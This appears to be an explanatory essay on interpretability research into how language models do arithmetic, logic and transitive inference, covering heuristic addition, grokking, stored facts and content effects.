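Errors are the easiest of these to observe. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku in effect picks the number closest to its rough estimate that has the right last digit. The answer is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is off by 6, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10. Someone who forgets to carry will also be wrong by 10, but only in sums that need a carry, and their answer will always be too low.

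| Sum | Correct answer | Carry forgotten | Estimate 6 too low | Estimate 6 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 31 + 42 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 83 |

A model that answers 83 for 31 + 42 has the last digit right but is off by 10, so it is probably estimating the size of the sum and working out the last digit separately, then combining the two. If it had memorised its sums, its errors should occur mostly on pairs that are rare in its training text, and there would be no reason for them to differ from the right answer by multiples of 10.

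Disabling parts of a model provides a second kind of evidence. If the model applies one rule, disabling the mechanism for that rule should harm all sums about equally, but if it uses a bag of heuristics, disabling the neurons for one heuristic should mainly harm the sums that fit it. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues tested 100 sums that fit it and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model answered correctly. They conclude that the combination of heuristics explains most of the model's accuracy.

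The difference between the methods is clearest with longer numbers. The schoolbook method needs only the sums of single digits and a procedure for moving to the next column, so it works for numbers of any length. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 does not help compute a 50-digit sum.

Even a method that works column by column can fail on some sums. In 44,445 + 55,555, the last column produces a carry that passes through the other four, because each of them adds up to 9. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so four such columns in a row occur once in 10,000 sums and would be rare in random training data. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found a weakness of this general sort in a one-layer transformer that they trained only to add. The model processed the digits in parallel streams, with different algorithms for different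 positions, and did badly on one rare kind of sum.

Such gaps are not inevitable. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that they trained a transformer to add whole numbers and verified its entire algorithm, including the rare cases. This is evidence against Zhang's claim that a transformer's MLPs cannot perform exact operations on symbols. However, their model learned only arithmetic, and training on ordinary text rewards perfect addition less.

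### Grokking

Some networks first memorise their training examples and much later acquire a general method. Researchers call this grokking.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, an example that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got every training example right but did poorly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

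The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights. It represents each number as an angle, and adds the angles of a and b with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k takes five different values. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or a multiple of 113, so every cosine has its maximum value of 1. With only k = 1, a neighbouring answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With k = 40, to take an arbitrary value, the same neighbour scores −0.61. A single high value of k creates false peaks elsewhere, but these fall in different places for different values of k, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

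Training favoured this method because it included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A compact method that covers every sum needs less total weight than a separate record of each one. Nanda and colleagues disabled the general mechanism, and then everything except that mechanism, at different stages of training. They found that the general mechanism was already growing while accuracy on new sums was still low. That accuracy rose only after weight decay had removed much of what the model had memorised.

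The case is a counterexample to the general argument that neural networks can't reason because they can only store and match what they have seen. It doesn't show that language models usually do more than this, because the network was tiny, trained on a single operation and went through the same examples thousands of times.

### Why comparison generalised and composition did not

Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning about facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, so the models could not have learned the answers from other text. In the composition task, each fact linked one entity to another, and the training text also included many of the two-hop facts that follow from combining two of these links. In the comparison task, entities had values for attributes such as age, and the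 model had to predict which of two entities had the larger value.

In both tasks, the models learned to answer new questions only after training continued long past the point where they knew the training examples. As a stricter test, the researchers taught the models some facts individually but never used them in a combined question during training. The models could answer new questions about these facts in the comparison task but not in the composition task.

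The reason is where the models stored the facts. In composition tasks, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. A fact that had never been used as the second one was stored only in the lower layers, so the upper layers could not look it up. In comparison tasks, the models looked up both values at once in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. A held-out fact was already stored in the lower layers, so the models could compare it like any other.

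This result resembles the failures of pretrained models to combine two invented facts. The composition mechanism was general in that it combined pairs of facts that had not appeared together in training, but it worked only on facts that training had stored where it could access them. The researchers suggested that letting layers share their stored facts would help, because the same rule could then access more of them.

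### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models, all of them above memorised text and shallow correlations. Features form the lowest level. The middle level consists of learned connections between features and the ability to keep track of changes in the world. The network for modular addition is an example of the highest level.

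A single model contains mechanisms from many of these levels, which they call a "motley mix". One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they changed this internal record of the board, the network chose moves that were legal only on the changed board. But the network also used narrow rules about particular squares, and neurons that tracked how far the game had progressed. Towards the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on its internal record of the board.

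Merullo and colleagues found broader evidence for the mixture in 2025. They measured how much a small change to different parts of a model's weights increases its average error. The increase is large for parts the model uses on many inputs and small for parts it uses on only a few. When they removed the parts used on only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

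That separation is encouraging for anyone who thinks that models reason, but Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a model may have a general mechanism and still answer using a shallower one. They cite research on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Models contain a circuit that tracks an argument's form, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions". The circuit is therefore only one of several influences on the answer.

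A model may have both a general circuit and a shortcut for the same task, so finding one does not rule out the other or show which the model will use next time. Beckmann and Queloz think people also rely on shortcuts but can override them and look for simpler principles in a way that models mostly do not.

### Circuits for propositional logic

Formal logic should be a favourable case for general rules, because its rules ignore content. Chen and colleagues tested four open models on short problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The correct answer is "True", because B is false. The problems covered 11 rules of logic, with the letters assigned at random. In about half of them, the model had to work out an intermediate value before it could find the answer. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps.

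For each problem, the researchers made a second version by changing one fact so that the answer flipped. They made 20,000 pairs with the facts before the formula and another 20,000 with the formula first.

| Model | Correct, facts first | Correct, formula first | Both versions of a pair correct, facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
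| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 35.1% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first two columns and about 25 per cent in the last. The Qwen models do much better than that, but Llama and Mistral are not far above it. A rule of logic gives the same answer whatever the order of the premises, but the Qwen models lost 13 points when the formula came first. In that order, the model processes the formula before it has any values to fill in, so the drop may reflect how the model processes text rather than the lack of a rule.

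To find out how the models reached their answers, Chen and colleagues used only pairs in which both versions were correct. They replaced the activity at different parts of the prompt with averages and found that the facts mattered most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the final question in the late layers. This order was the same in all four models and did not change when the formula came first.

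They also copied activity from the original problem into the altered one. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the influence on the answer moved from the word "True" or "False" to the letter in the formula that stood for that value, as one would expect if the model were filling in the variables. The effect was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, although the paper's discussion calls it universal. In the late layers, the models still drew on the stated facts, and more so for harder problems (average correlation 0.45).

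The researchers identified attention heads that seemed to mark the boundaries between clauses, gather information within a clause, or fetch truth values. In the Qwen models, disabling these heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling other heads chosen at random. In Mistral, disabling random heads also reduced accuracy considerably, so the test provides little evidence about what particular heads do there.

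The study gives good evidence that the Qwen models attach values to arbitrary letters and bring them together in a consistent order. Chen and colleagues say that they don't know whether the MLPs then apply the rule by carrying out logical operations or in some other way. A formula with two variables has only four possible combinations of values, so a model could store the result for each one and look it up, much as people do when they learn logic from truth tables. Getting the values of A and B into the right places is the more general part of the process, and a remembered link cannot do that for letters assigned at random.

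### Transitive inference

The relation "taller than" allows more possibilities than a truth table, because a chain of comparisons can be any length. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe. Psychologists call this transitive inference. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that people and networks can make such inferences in two ways.

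One strategy, called geometric, relies on each thing's place in a learned order, such as an order of sizes. This is how most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even if they have never compared the two. The other strategy, called algebraic, works through stated comparisons one at a time, as in the example about Leo.

The strategies should produce opposite patterns of error. If a person has a slightly noisy sense of each item's rank, items far apart in the order are easier to tell apart. Items far apart are harder if the person goes through the comparisons one by one, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The table shows this with invented numbers, assuming normally distributed noise in each rank with a standard deviation of 1.5 places, and a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right.

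| Places apart in the order | Correct from learned ranks | Correct from a chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 95% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 74% |

Russin and colleagues first tested 40 people, who learned an order of seven items with feedback. When answering from memory about these items, people were more accurate for items further apart in the order. They were less accurate and slower for items further apart when they had to use stated comparisons between new items.

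Language models showed the same contrast. The researchers asked them about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about invented ones, such as people by height, with the comparisons given in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between the compared items for familiar orders and fell with it for new ones. The models did better on new orders when they wrote out their reasoning. Of 19 models, 18 needed more written reasoning for new orders than for familiar ones, and more as the distance grew.

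The geometric strategy has elements of both stored cases and general rules. It needs a stored rank for every item, but it uses the same comparison for any two items, as in the comparison task that Wang and colleagues used. A model that stored "windmills are larger than toasters" as a separate link would not be expected to do better when the sizes were further apart.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model knows

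Russin and colleagues also tested the two strategies in conflict. They trained small transformers on many orders of the same items, with one order much more common than the rest, then gave them prompts with comparisons that reversed the common order. When the networks answered immediately, their answers matched the prompt less often than chance for all pairs of items that were not neighbours, so they were mostly following the common order they had learned. When they could write intermediate steps first, they increasingly followed the prompt, and items further apart needed more steps.

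Large language models showed a milder form of the same effect. The researchers tested 110 combinations of a model and a real-world order, such as US states by population. In 81 of them, the model's immediate answers were more accurate when the prompt matched the real order than when the prompt reversed it. Models did worse on reversed orders when they knew the real order better. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on reversed orders rose when the model could write more reasoning.

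To test whether the two strategies use different mechanisms, the researchers intervened in one of the models, Qwen3-32B. They found a direction in its internal activity that represented an item's familiar rank. Removing it made the model worse at answering from memory but did not harm its answers after written reasoning. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the comparisons in the prompt had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model's memory of an order is separate from its use of the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model applies a rule to the prompt, because disrupting how it reads the prompt would harm any method that uses it.

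Training determines which strategy a network acquires. Russin and colleagues trained small networks on 100 orders of the same items and varied how common each order was. When all were equally common, the networks learned to use the prompt but did not memorise the orders well. When one order dominated, they memorised it but used the prompt less well. They did both when the most common order made up between about 61 and 92 per cent of the training examples. Both strategies are useful to a model trained on ordinary text, because some facts in it hardly vary, like the relative sizes of animals, and others change with every story, like the heights of characters.

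### Familiar content helps people too

Prior knowledge affects people's reasoning as well as language models' answers, even though an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject. The effect therefore doesn't prove that language models don't reason, since it would equally prove that people don't. In another experiment, Russin and colleagues gave 99 people eight statements that ranked nine animals by weight, and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. About half saw the real order and the rest saw a shuffled one. People who saw the shuffled order were less accurate, especially when the statements contradicted what they knew about the two animals.

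Psychologists call such results content effects. Millière notes that people and language models both show them on several standard reasoning tests, including syllogisms, and have similar overall accuracy. In people, the effects are stronger under a time limit, which fits the idea that people answer quickly from familiar knowledge and can correct the answer by reasoning more slowly. But Russin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took their time, reasoned aloud from the premises, and still favoured believable conclusions, so familiar content can evidently influence reasoning as well as replace it.

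The size and direction of the content effect are more informative than its existence. When the prompt reverses a real order, a model that relied only on what it already knew would never agree with the prompt, one that guessed would agree half the time, and one that followed the stated comparisons perfectly would always agree. The small transformers' immediate answers agreed less than half the time, so at that point they were relying more on prior knowledge than on the prompt. A model that scored 85 per cent on reversed orders and 95 per cent on real ones would also show a content effect, but it would be using the order in the prompt most of the time.
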